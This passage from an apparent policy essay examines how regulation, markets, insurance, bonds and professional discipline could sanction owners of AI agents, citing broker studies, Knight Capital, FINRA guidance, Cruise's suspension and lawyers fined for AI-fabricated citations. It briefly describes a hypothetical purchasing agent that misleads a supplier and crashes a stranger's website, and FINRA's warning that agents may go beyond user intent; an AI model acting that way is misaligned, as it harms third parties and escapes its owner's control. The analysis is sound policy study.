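Egan and colleagues accidentally got a chance to test disclosure. Their 2016 paper had room to list only the 20 firms with the highest misconduct rates, so it left out the next 20, which also had high rates. Outlets such as Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* covered the ranking, according to ThinkAdvisor's *'Naming and Shaming' Discourages Advisor Misconduct* (2025). One named firm told reporters that it knew it had a problem and was getting rid of repeat offenders.

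The researchers later compared the two groups. The share of advisers with a record fell from about 12.3% to 11% at the 20 named firms and was essentially unchanged at the next 20. The information about individual advisers had been public before 2016, but the ranking was new in attaching it to firms' names. This is fairly good evidence that firms respond to publicity about the people who work for them.

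The study is weaker evidence that customers became safer. Its outcome is the share of advisers with a past record, which a firm can lower by dismissing people. At a firm with 5,000 advisers, a drop from 12.3% to 11% means 65 fewer advisers with records, and some of the 65 presumably found jobs elsewhere. To show deterrence, the study would need to find fewer new offences by advisers who stayed, or fewer across the industry. Firms at the top of a ranking also tend to fall back a little over time, because chance helped put them there. This is less of a concern here because records stay with an adviser for years, but comparing these firms with the next 20 does not eliminate it.

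The named firms still had advisers with records of misconduct. ThinkAdvisor gives Oppenheimer's later rate as 17.02%, or about 315 of its 1,851 advisers. In *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), Egan, Matvos and Seru put the industry-wide share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen, close to the figure in their earlier study.

### Deleting complaints

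Expungement, the removal of allegations from a broker's public record, gives more direct evidence on whether that record affects the broker's later conduct. In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) identified 6,660 expungement requests between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

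Brokers who had obtained an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Expungement is supposed to remove complaints that don't belong on a broker's record, and if arbitrators had mostly been removing unfounded ones, these brokers should have been no more likely than others to do so. The deleted records therefore contained information that customers and employers could have used.

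That comparison cannot show whether deleting a record makes a broker behave worse, because brokers who ask for expungement may differ from others in many ways. To get around this, Honigsberg and Jacob used the random assignment of arbitrators to requests. Some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so two brokers with similar histories can get different results through luck alone. Using this variation, Honigsberg and Jacob found that brokers whose requests succeeded were more likely to reoffend than those whose requests failed. Successful requests also improved brokers' long-term career prospects.

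A visible record therefore seems to reduce later misconduct, and it could do so in at least three ways. The broker may be afraid of adding to it. Customers and employers may become more careful, which gives the broker fewer chances to cheat. Or the broker may leave the industry because nobody wants to hire them. The effect on careers suggests that the last two matter. They would also be more useful for AI agents, since they don't require the agent to be afraid.

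The method also measures the effect only on brokers whose cases were close enough for the choice of arbitrator to matter. Deleting a complaint that every arbitrator would reject as baseless might have no effect on later conduct. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023, so the approval rate may have changed since the study.

Owners of AI agents would want to clean up their records, just as brokers did. A registry of agent incidents would need a way to remove false reports, or competitors could ruin an owner with invented ones. But if owners could have reports removed as easily as brokers did, the registry would be less useful.

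### When software places the orders

Brokerage firms have used software to trade for decades, and regulators have had to decide who is responsible for what it does. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, after some firms had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the firm's name without checking them first. The rule requires a firm with access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The firm must have direct and exclusive authority over these controls, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

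Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, was the first firm to be penalised under the rule. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight installed new code on the system that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012 that server started running a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending orders even after they had been filled.

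In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost the firm over $460 million. Before trading opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Knight needed a rescue from investors within days and merged with another firm the following year.

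The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. A larger fine probably wouldn't have made Knight more careful, since the mistake itself could put the firm out of business. Despite that incentive, Knight lacked the right controls. Of the four conditions, the case met tracing and cost but not control. A rule that requires a particular safeguard can help in such a case, because the owner doesn't have to work out which safeguard is missing.

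Knight also differs from the heating firm because it bore most of the harm itself. When the purchasing agent crashes the engineer's website, the heating firm loses nothing unless somebody makes it pay. Knight's case therefore better illustrates how quickly software can go wrong, and what happens when nobody knows how to stop it, than how owners behave when others bear the harm.

FINRA has also placed personal responsibility on the people behind the software. Since 2017, brokerage firm employees who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a trading algorithm have had to pass an exam and register as securities traders, which gives them a licence they can lose. The same requirement applies to those who supervise that work from day to day.

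The same approach could apply to AI agents, with the person who configures an agent holding a licence. It would work less well for the underlying model, which a brokerage firm usually gets from an outside developer. FINRA's registration requirement covers people who work for brokerage firms, so FINRA does not license the developer's engineers.

### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA has not written separate rules for AI agents. FINRA (2025) added a chapter to its annual oversight report on generative AI, which produces text, code or other content. There it said that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and it named Rule 3110. A firm that relies on AI to help supervise may also need to consider how reliable and accurate the model is.

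The chapter warns that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct why they did something. A badly chosen reward could also lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, much as a sales target can with a human broker. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor which systems an agent can reach, where to require human approval, and how to track and restrict what the agent does. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

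These are suggestions, and the report says it creates no new legal requirements, but they could still have legal effects. In brokerage, they may begin to supply the standard of careful conduct that Cheong and colleagues find missing for AI agents. A firm that had followed FINRA's suggestions would find it easier to argue that its supervision was reasonable, and one that had ignored them would have to explain why.

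The older rules do not fit AI agents perfectly. The SEC's power over failures to supervise applies when "another person" commits a violation, and an AI agent is not a person. Rule 3110 fits better because it requires procedures for a firm's types of business as well as for the people who work there. If an agent misled a customer, a regulator might also accuse the firm of breaking the law directly.

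InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (January 2026) reported that firms were beginning to use agents to talk to staff or clients, write software, and look for fraud or suspicious trades. Firms were also exploring agents that could devise trading strategies and carry out the orders, with varying amounts of human oversight. Most firms' use of generative AI was more modest, and the most common purpose FINRA had found was summarising documents.

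FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, was more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the report suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems and keeping them out of systems that trade, make payments or change customers' accounts. It also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. That authority matters because a faulty system can do serious damage quickly, as Knight's did in 45 minutes.

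Keeping an agent out of the payment system is what Arlen and Kraakman call a preventive measure, and it works whether or not anyone reads the logs. But it also rules out some of the uses that firms were exploring in January. A firm that expects large savings from a trading agent may therefore accept the risk, especially while the advice remains optional.

A quarter of FINRA's member firms report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. This figure includes firms that use the technology only to summarise documents, so the share with agents must be smaller. It also gives a firm with ten employees the same weight as one with ten thousand, and does not measure how many of these firms have adopted the suggested safeguards.

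### Differences between brokers and agents

Unlike AI agents, brokers fear for their own careers. The studies do not separate the effect of this fear from that of firms' supervision, so their results probably overstate what the same rules would achieve with agents.

Agents are in some ways easier to supervise than brokers. A dishonest broker often has a personal reason to deceive the firm, such as commission, and can do it by telephone or over lunch. The purchasing agent keeps no commission, and the heating firm can record everything the agent sends. A developer that learns of a fault can also correct it in every copy of the agent, whereas retraining one broker does nothing for the others. Supervision that relies on inspection may therefore work better for agents than for people, as long as somebody does the inspecting.

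BrokerCheck also depends on customers, who receive statements from their brokerage firm, notice missing money and know where to complain. The supplier might never find out about the false quote, and the engineer isn't a customer. A record built mainly from customers' complaints would miss much of the harm that AI agents do to other people.

There are only a few thousand brokerage firms, and each needs permission to operate. FINRA can examine them regularly and penalize the worst. By contrast, the heating firm did not need anyone's permission to use its purchasing agent. Licensing every owner would be expensive, but regulators could require licences only for owners whose agents handle other people's money or do similarly risky work.

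Many owners would also be too small for the supervision Rule 3110 describes. If a brokerage firm is too small to keep its supervisors independent of the people they oversee, FINRA lets it document the reason and explain how it will supervise them anyway. At the heating firm, which has twelve employees, the person best placed to check the purchasing agent is probably the office manager who told it to cut costs.

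## How customers, investors, insurers and lenders punish misconduct

No regulator like FINRA checks how the heating firm supervises its purchasing agent, but the firm's suppliers, customers, insurer and bank can each punish misconduct by refusing to deal with the firm or by charging it more. These private sanctions are hard to observe because a customer who leaves seldom explains why. Economists have mostly studied them through the share prices of large companies, since investors pay less for shares in a company they expect to lose business.

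### Separating reputation from fines

An event study estimates how much value a company loses when bad news about it comes out. The researcher first works out how the company's shares normally move with the stock market, often from about a year of earlier prices. The abnormal return is the part of a day's price change that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × R_m),

where R is the return on the company's shares and R_m is the return on the market. The earlier prices supply α, the shares' usual drift, and β, their sensitivity to the market. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react.

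Suppose a company worth $1 billion admits to overcharging customers and must pay $10 million in fines and compensation. Its shares fall 5.2% on a day when the market falls 1%. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the shares would have fallen 1.2% anyway, so the abnormal return is −4%, a loss of $40 million. Subtracting the $10 million in payments leaves an estimated reputational loss of $30 million.

That remainder can also include the earnings a company loses when it stops overcharging, even if every customer stays, and the cost of lawsuits that investors expect but nobody has filed yet. The remainder is also only a forecast by investors, who may misjudge how customers will react.

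### Accounting fraud

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 American companies that federal authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value on the days when news of the cases came out. About a quarter of the loss was a correction of share prices that had been too high while the accounts were false. Legal penalties explained 9% of the loss, and the study attributes the remaining two-thirds to damaged reputation.

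A few large cases dominate the dollar losses, which averaged $397 million per company but had a median of $21 million. American cases also tend to unfold over several years, so the study had to add up abnormal returns from many announcements, some of which may have contained other bad news.

The losses are still very large, and they did not deter these 585 companies. Their managers may have expected not to be caught, or may have benefited from a high share price while shareholders bore most of the risk. A similar problem could arise at the heating firm if the office manager earned a bonus for keeping the cost of parts low and the proprietor bore the losses from a bad reputation.

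### Financial penalties in Britain

Britain offered a cleaner test until about 2011, because its financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange generally announced a case only once they had finished it and set the penalty. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) started with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011 and kept 40 that involved listed companies, had not leaked to the press and came with full details of what the company had to pay.

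In 26 of these cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example through lax controls on money laundering or by manipulating a market. The average results, as a share of each company's value, were:

| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
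| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change left after these payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

At the rates in the first column, a company worth £10 billion would pay £31 million and lose another £231 million in reputation. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. It did not depend on the size of those payments.

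Third-party cases drew higher fines on average, so the difference between the columns does not come from regulators treating those cases as trivial. Lost profits do not seem to explain it either, because among the cases that harmed customers or investors, share prices fell no further when the misconduct had clearly been profitable.

But with only 14 cases, the small rise in the second column is well within the range of chance, and the data are compatible with a real fall of around 2%. The estimated fall for harm to customers and investors is also uncertain. It shrinks from 2.62% to 1.32% when Armour and colleagues add back cases with leaks or other complications.

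### Pollution

Pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies lost market value when they broke environmental rules, but the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. Larger penalties went with larger losses. The asset manager Mirova, in a summary with the same title, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148.

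*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and again found no significant reputational loss, either in the original data or in more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies paying them. A weakness of relying on fines for this kind of harm is that a legislature or regulator has to keep raising them as companies grow.

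### The supplier and the engineer

These studies suggest that markets punish businesses heavily for harming counterparties but little, if at all, for harming third parties. This is probably because people punish a business mainly to protect themselves. A customer who reads that a bank sold unsuitable mortgages may worry about their own mortgage, but has less reason to leave a bank that failed to report its share trades.

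The heating firm therefore has more to fear from the misled supplier than from the damage to the retired engineer's website. Homeowners choosing someone to replace a boiler are unlikely to care that the firm's software crashed a stranger's site. A client who gave the agent access to its own computer systems might care.

The pollution studies imply that a firm that causes harm like the engineer's will lose roughly what the law makes it pay. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators' penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties. A court that awards the engineer only the cost of a technician does not make up for the missing reputational loss.

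Every company in these studies was publicly traded. A firm with twelve employees might lose half its business over a story that would hardly affect a bank, or it might lose nothing because no newspaper would print the story.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Few studies examine how markets react to AI incidents, and even fewer seem to follow what customers do afterwards. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, with larger drops at smaller companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits the older pattern, since an inaccurate service directly affects the people who pay for it.

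Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report an average abnormal loss of 21%, about eight times what British companies lost for harming their own customers. But the study covers only five firms, so unrelated bad news at one of them could account for much of the average.

Company filings provide indirect evidence about which harms companies expect to pay for. Publicly traded American companies must disclose risks that could matter to investors. According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of S&P 500 companies mention reputational risk from AI, more than mention any other AI risk. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared such warnings with 1,901 AI incidents. Companies disclosed the relevant kind of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures,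 such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

This resembles the contrast between counterparties and third parties, but the dividing line may be whether the victim can sue. Tesla had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before 93% of its incidents. It warns investors about accidents involving its driver-assistance features, and strangers injured in those accidents can sue. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies that only deployed an AI system, as the owner of a purchased agent does, had warned of the relevant risk in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one. They observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

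Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may simply have taken the risk into account earlier. But the finding also means that a company might limit the fall in its share price by adding a sentence to its annual report, which costs less than supervising an agent.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to test whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns. Only news about misinformation had a consistent effect. The study measured companies' exposure to the news, whether or not they had done anything wrong, so it does not show how investors respond to misconduct.

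*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by chatbots and similar applications, classifies almost 90% of them as damaging to the reputation of the organisation that deployed the system. The figure is almost certainly too high for failures in general, because the collection contains only cases that became public. The consequences were severe in about a fifth of the damaging cases, and in these the organisation often took the system offline. Withdrawing a bad chatbot protects the public, but an organisation can do that without learning to supervise one.

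Share prices provide little information about most owners. Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, three-quarters involved no company that files reports with the SEC.

Some evidence suggests that publicity can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies reduced gaps in their systems' error rates after an outside audit published them. In both cases someone had measured the problem and publicly linked it to a named company, which nobody does for the purchasing agent's emails.

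### Suppliers and banks as lenders

A supplier that lets a customer pay later is lending it money. Suppose the heating firm buys $20,000 of parts a month from the misled supplier and pays after sixty days, so it owes about $40,000 at any time. If the supplier starts demanding payment with each order, the firm has to borrow that $40,000 elsewhere. At 10% interest, this costs $4,000 a year, compared with the $300 the firm saved from a 15% discount on a $2,000 pump.

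A bank is less likely than the supplier to discover the lie. Banks see late payments, falling revenue and court judgments, so a false quote would affect the firm's loan only after it had cost the firm money or led to a lawsuit. The bank would then react to the firm's weaker finances, and it might never learn that an agent was involved.

Lenders' reactions are difficult to separate from everyone else's. The reputational loss that Karpoff, Lee and Martin measured includes higher financing costs as well as lost sales, and they found weak evidence that it was larger at companies that relied on debt. Durongkadej and colleagues found a higher risk of bankruptcy at financial firms with AI incidents than at those without. Lenders would presumably charge such firms more, but firms that were already weak may have more incidents. Neither study shows that higher borrowing costs made anyone supervise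 more closely.

### Insurance

An insurer learns about misconduct when somebody makes a claim, or when it questions the owner before renewing a policy. Unlike most customers, it has a reason to care about harm to strangers, because it may have to pay for that harm. Suppose the engineer recovers $8,000 from the heating firm. The firm pays the first $1,000, its insurer pays the rest, and the insurer then raises the premium by $1,000 a year for three years. The firm has borne $4,000 of the harm. If the firm had not been legally liable to the engineer, the insurer would have had nothing to pay and probably no reason to raise the premium.

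The example also illustrates the standard objection to insurance. Without a policy the firm would have borne all $8,000, so insurance has halved its incentive to be careful.

Basing premiums on past claims restores some of the incentive, but it works poorly for small owners. An owner with a 5% chance of a serious claim each year has a 77% chance of going five years without one, compared with 90% for a more careful owner whose annual chance is 2%. Most careless owners therefore have the same clean record as careful ones. The alternative is class rating, under which everyone in a line of business pays a similar premium. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) describes insurance for professional firms as class-rated with some adjustment for each firm's record.

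Evidence that claims-based premiums make policyholders more careful is mixed even for workplace injuries, where American insurers have used them for decades. An employer can reduce its premium by preventing injuries or by discouraging injured workers from filing claims. An owner of AI agents would have the same choice if it could quietly pay off a victim or leave the victim unsure whose agent was responsible.

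Shavell offers a better reply to the objection, which is that insured owners still take care if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Bauer models professional firms that use AI and want to convince clients that their staff can still catch its mistakes. A firm promises to pay for errors, and an insurer backs part of the promise. With probability q, the insurer's audit reveals how good the firm is, and the premium then reflects that firm's risk. Otherwise the firm pays a standard premium.

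The same idea applies to the sole trader from the economic models, whose agent had a 5% chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage. Spending $1,830 worth of time on checking cut the risk to 2%. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $2,000 for a careful trader and $5,000 for a careless one. If half of all traders are careful and the insurer cannot tell which ones, everyone pays $3,500 and checking saves the trader nothing. With audits, a careful trader pays on average q × $3,000 less than a careless one, so checking is worthwhile if q is above 0.61.

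A trader with only $30,000 would not have checked the agent even without insurance, so insurance does not make that trader less careful. For that trader, a policy with good audits is an improvement. The objection that insurance weakens the incentive to check the agent is stronger for a wealthy owner, whose own money would be at risk without insurance.

Bauer also finds that when an insurer never audits, a larger policy does not widen the range of jobs for which clients can tell good firms from bad ones. This result is theoretical and uses invented parameter values, and it doesn't show how often insurers audit. A good audit of an agent's owner might be cheap, since logs could show which messages a person approved and how long each approval took, though an owner could fake review by waiting before approving every message.

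### Policies that exclude AI

In January 2026, according to Bauer, American general liability policies began to carry clauses that exclude generative AI. These basic policies pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. During 2025 and 2026, insurers also began to sell separate cover for AI liability, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

When an insurer excludes harm caused by AI agents, the owner bears the risk again. A wealthy owner then has more reason to supervise an agent or stop using it. An owner with few assets couldn't have paid much anyway, so the main effect is that victims go uncompensated. The exclusion is also a blunt sanction if an insurer applies it to every owner, because even those who have done nothing wrong lose cover and can't regain it by taking more care.

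Insurers could use exclusions more selectively. The heating firm's insurer might agree to leave out the exclusion if the firm capped its agent's requests and kept it away from the payment system. This would reward the firm for taking precautions before any claim arose. It is too early to know whether insurers do this widely, or whether owners who lost cover have become more careful.

The clauses may matter less to the engineer than they seem to, because the heating firm's policy might not have covered the corrupted database even before 2026. Standard general liability policies typically do not count electronic data as property that can be damaged.

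### Surety bonds

A surety bond is a promise by a third company, the surety, to pay if a business fails to meet a specified obligation. Many American states require building contractors to have one before getting a licence. A customer whose contractor abandons the job can claim on the bond, and the surety investigates and pays if the claim is valid.

Unlike an insurer, the surety then demands its money back from the contractor. Owners of small firms often have to guarantee the repayment personally, so closing the company does not always free them from the debt. Suppose the heating firm pays $500 a year, or 2%, for a $25,000 bond. After a valid claim for the full amount, it would owe the surety $25,000, and its next bond might cost 10%, or $2,500 a year. If no surety would issue it a new bond, the firm could lose its licence.

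In principle, a bond gives owners a stronger incentive than insurance does. Like a stake on a blockchain, it also affects owners with few business assets, but it doesn't require them to lock up the full amount. However, a bond covers only the obligations it names, usually to customers, workers or a public authority. The engineer probably couldn't claim on a contractor's bond, and a supplier who had sold a pump too cheaply would have difficulty doing so. A state could instead require owners of high-risk agents to post a bond payable to anyone an agent harmed.

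Sureties check a contractor's finances and record before they issue a bond, which keeps some bad firms out. There is little evidence on whether being bonded makes firms take more care. A lower rate of complaints among bonded contractors would not show that it does, because sureties had already screened those contractors.

### Disputed card payments

If the heating firm's agent takes card payments for surplus pumps and never sends the pumps, buyers can ask their banks to reverse the charges. The firm loses the money from each sale and usually pays a fee. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also count the disputes. When a merchant has too many, the network can charge the merchant's bank, which normally passes the cost on to the merchant. The bank may also hold back part of the merchant's takings as security, or close the account.

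Mastercard runs a database of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as excessive disputes. Other banks consult it before they accept a new merchant, and a listing generally lasts five years. This makes it harder for an owner to start again under another trading name, especially if the listing names the people behind the business.

The card system works without press coverage or a lawsuit, because buyers notice when a pump has not arrived and can complain from their phones. But it works only for people who paid by card, which excludes the misled supplier and the engineer. Card networks also tend to act only above a minimum number of disputes a month, which a small seller may never reach.

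Merchants have a clear reason to keep disputes down, and can do so by sending the right goods or refunding unhappy buyers quickly. Some have instead spread their sales across accounts in the names of several companies to keep each account below the dispute limit. A fall in recorded disputes is therefore weak evidence of better conduct.

The penalty for a shopping agent's mistake could also fall on the wrong party. Suppose a customer's agent orders six pumps instead of one, and the customer disputes the charge. The dispute counts against the shop, which correctly delivered six pumps, and the customer who used the agent may lose nothing.

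## Suspended permits and disciplined lawyers

Brokerage firms answer for human salespeople, but licensed companies and people in two other fields have had to answer for automated systems. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi operator, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. Courts have also caught hundreds of lawyers citing fake cases generated by an AI system.

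### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

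The next day, Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that Cruise showed the officials a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not tell them it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

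Cruise also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. In a sworn declaration filed with the CPUC (2023), a staff member stated that on 3 October Cruise did not disclose the dragging. According to another declaration to the CPUC, the full video arrived on 19 October, after staff had formally asked for footage.

Cruise was less consistent with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Employees tried to show the agency the full video online, but the part with the dragging did not play. They sent a copy the same day, but omitted the dragging from the written report they filed that afternoon and from another ten days after the crash. Cruise maintained that it had acted in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, and it described the dragging in an updated report the following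 month. It later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false report to impede a federal investigation.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's silence about it. Its order on the public-service permit cited the misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension had no set length, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), and Cruise could resume testing only after showing that it had corrected the problems. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported.

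The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and federal prosecutors $500,000. It first offered the CPUC $75,000, but agreed to $112,500 after the CPUC asked why it should not pay that amount, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum. The higher figure came to $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld the full details, and did not take the victim's injury into account. The victim received $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

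### What other operators could learn

In December 2024 General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The three fines total about $2.1 million, less than one day of those savings. If the sanctions hurt General Motors, they did so through lost permits and lost trust.

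General Motors might have given up on robotaxis even without Cruise's suspension. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand the business, and growing competition. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* noted that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was expanding into more cities while General Motors withdrew. The suspension probably helped Waymo get ahead, but other carmakers gave up without being suspended. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022. By the end of 2024 Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, as Mathews (2024) reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*.

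The easiest lesson for other operators to draw from Cruise's case was to tell regulators everything immediately, because Cruise's omissions featured in every official sanction. That lesson is useful, but an operator can follow it without making its cars safer. Testing whether other operators became more careful would require comparing the completeness of their crash reports, and the behaviour of their cars, before and after October 2023. The comparison would not isolate the effect of Cruise's suspension, because federal regulators were also investigating other operators over their own crashes.

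Nobody can observe whether the sanction reformed Cruise either, because the company no longer operates. That was one of NHTSA's reasons for closing its investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, which had found five collisions, three of them with injuries. The suspension protected pedestrians by taking Cruise's cars off the road, whether or not the threat of losing a permit deters anyone.

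Unlike most owners of AI agents, Cruise had also developed the software itself and could change it in all 950 cars. The heating firm can restrict its purchasing agent but cannot retrain the underlying model. Everyone knew the car was Cruise's, but regulators depended on the company for the video of what the car had done. An agent's owner may likewise hold the only complete log of its actions.

### Newer rules for driverless cars

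Suspending a permit is too severe a penalty for an illegal turn, but until recently California's police had few alternatives. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no human driver. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV.

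The notice lets the DMV see a pattern of minor violations and step in before a car injures someone, though it carries no fine of its own. The SEC reasoned similarly in 1963 when it asked for penalties milder than closing a brokerage firm. It is too early to know whether the notices change how operators program their cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have a company that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, and a licensed operator takes on duties for journeys without such a person. The regulator can fine a company or suspend its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator, with a more serious offence when someone dies or suffers serious injury. That offence closely matches what Cruise did. In June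 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record of its effects yet.

### A lawyer's duty to check

Lawyers who use AI are in some ways a better test, because there are so many of them. A lawyer who signs a document for an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the court's rules that they made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. The American Bar Association confirmed in 2024 that lawyers' existing duties cover generative AI, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such cases, quotes a Florida court's ruling that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite.

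Paying for a specialist tool does not remove the duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer had used a product from Westlaw, a major legal database, and the court held that the risk of errors remained.

Sanctioning the user of an AI system should work here if it works anywhere. The lawyer's name is on the document, so tracing is immediate, and the sanction can threaten the lawyer's livelihood. The lawyer also has nearly complete control, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Of the four conditions, only the lawyer's response is in serious doubt.

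### From *Mata* to the sanctions of 2026

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, compared the orders in several later cases:

| Case | Sanction | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023) | $5,000 | False and misleading statements to the court |
| *People v. Crabill* (November 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation | The lawyer noticed the problem, kept quiet and then blamed an intern |
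| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (December 2025 and March 2026) | $110,204 | The corrected filing dropped the fake cases but kept the claims they supported |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) | $2,500 | The lawyer was not forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from that court | The lawyers did not disclose the AI use when they corrected the filing |

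In 2026, an Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator, an amount that an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called a Canadian record. In New York the same year, a judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case this way also punishes the client, who may have known nothing about the citations.

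These cases are not typical. Vaquill AI found 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database by October 2026. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment, and the median payment was $3,000. Courts also respond differently to similar conduct. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* contrasts one that only scolded a lawyer with a Texas bankruptcy court that imposed real sanctions.

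The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. This is similar to the reduced penalties that Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies that report misconduct, but it mostly rewards lawyers who are candid after somebody has noticed the problem. A lawyer who discovers an invented case that nobody else has noticed may still do better by saying nothing.

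### Counting the cases

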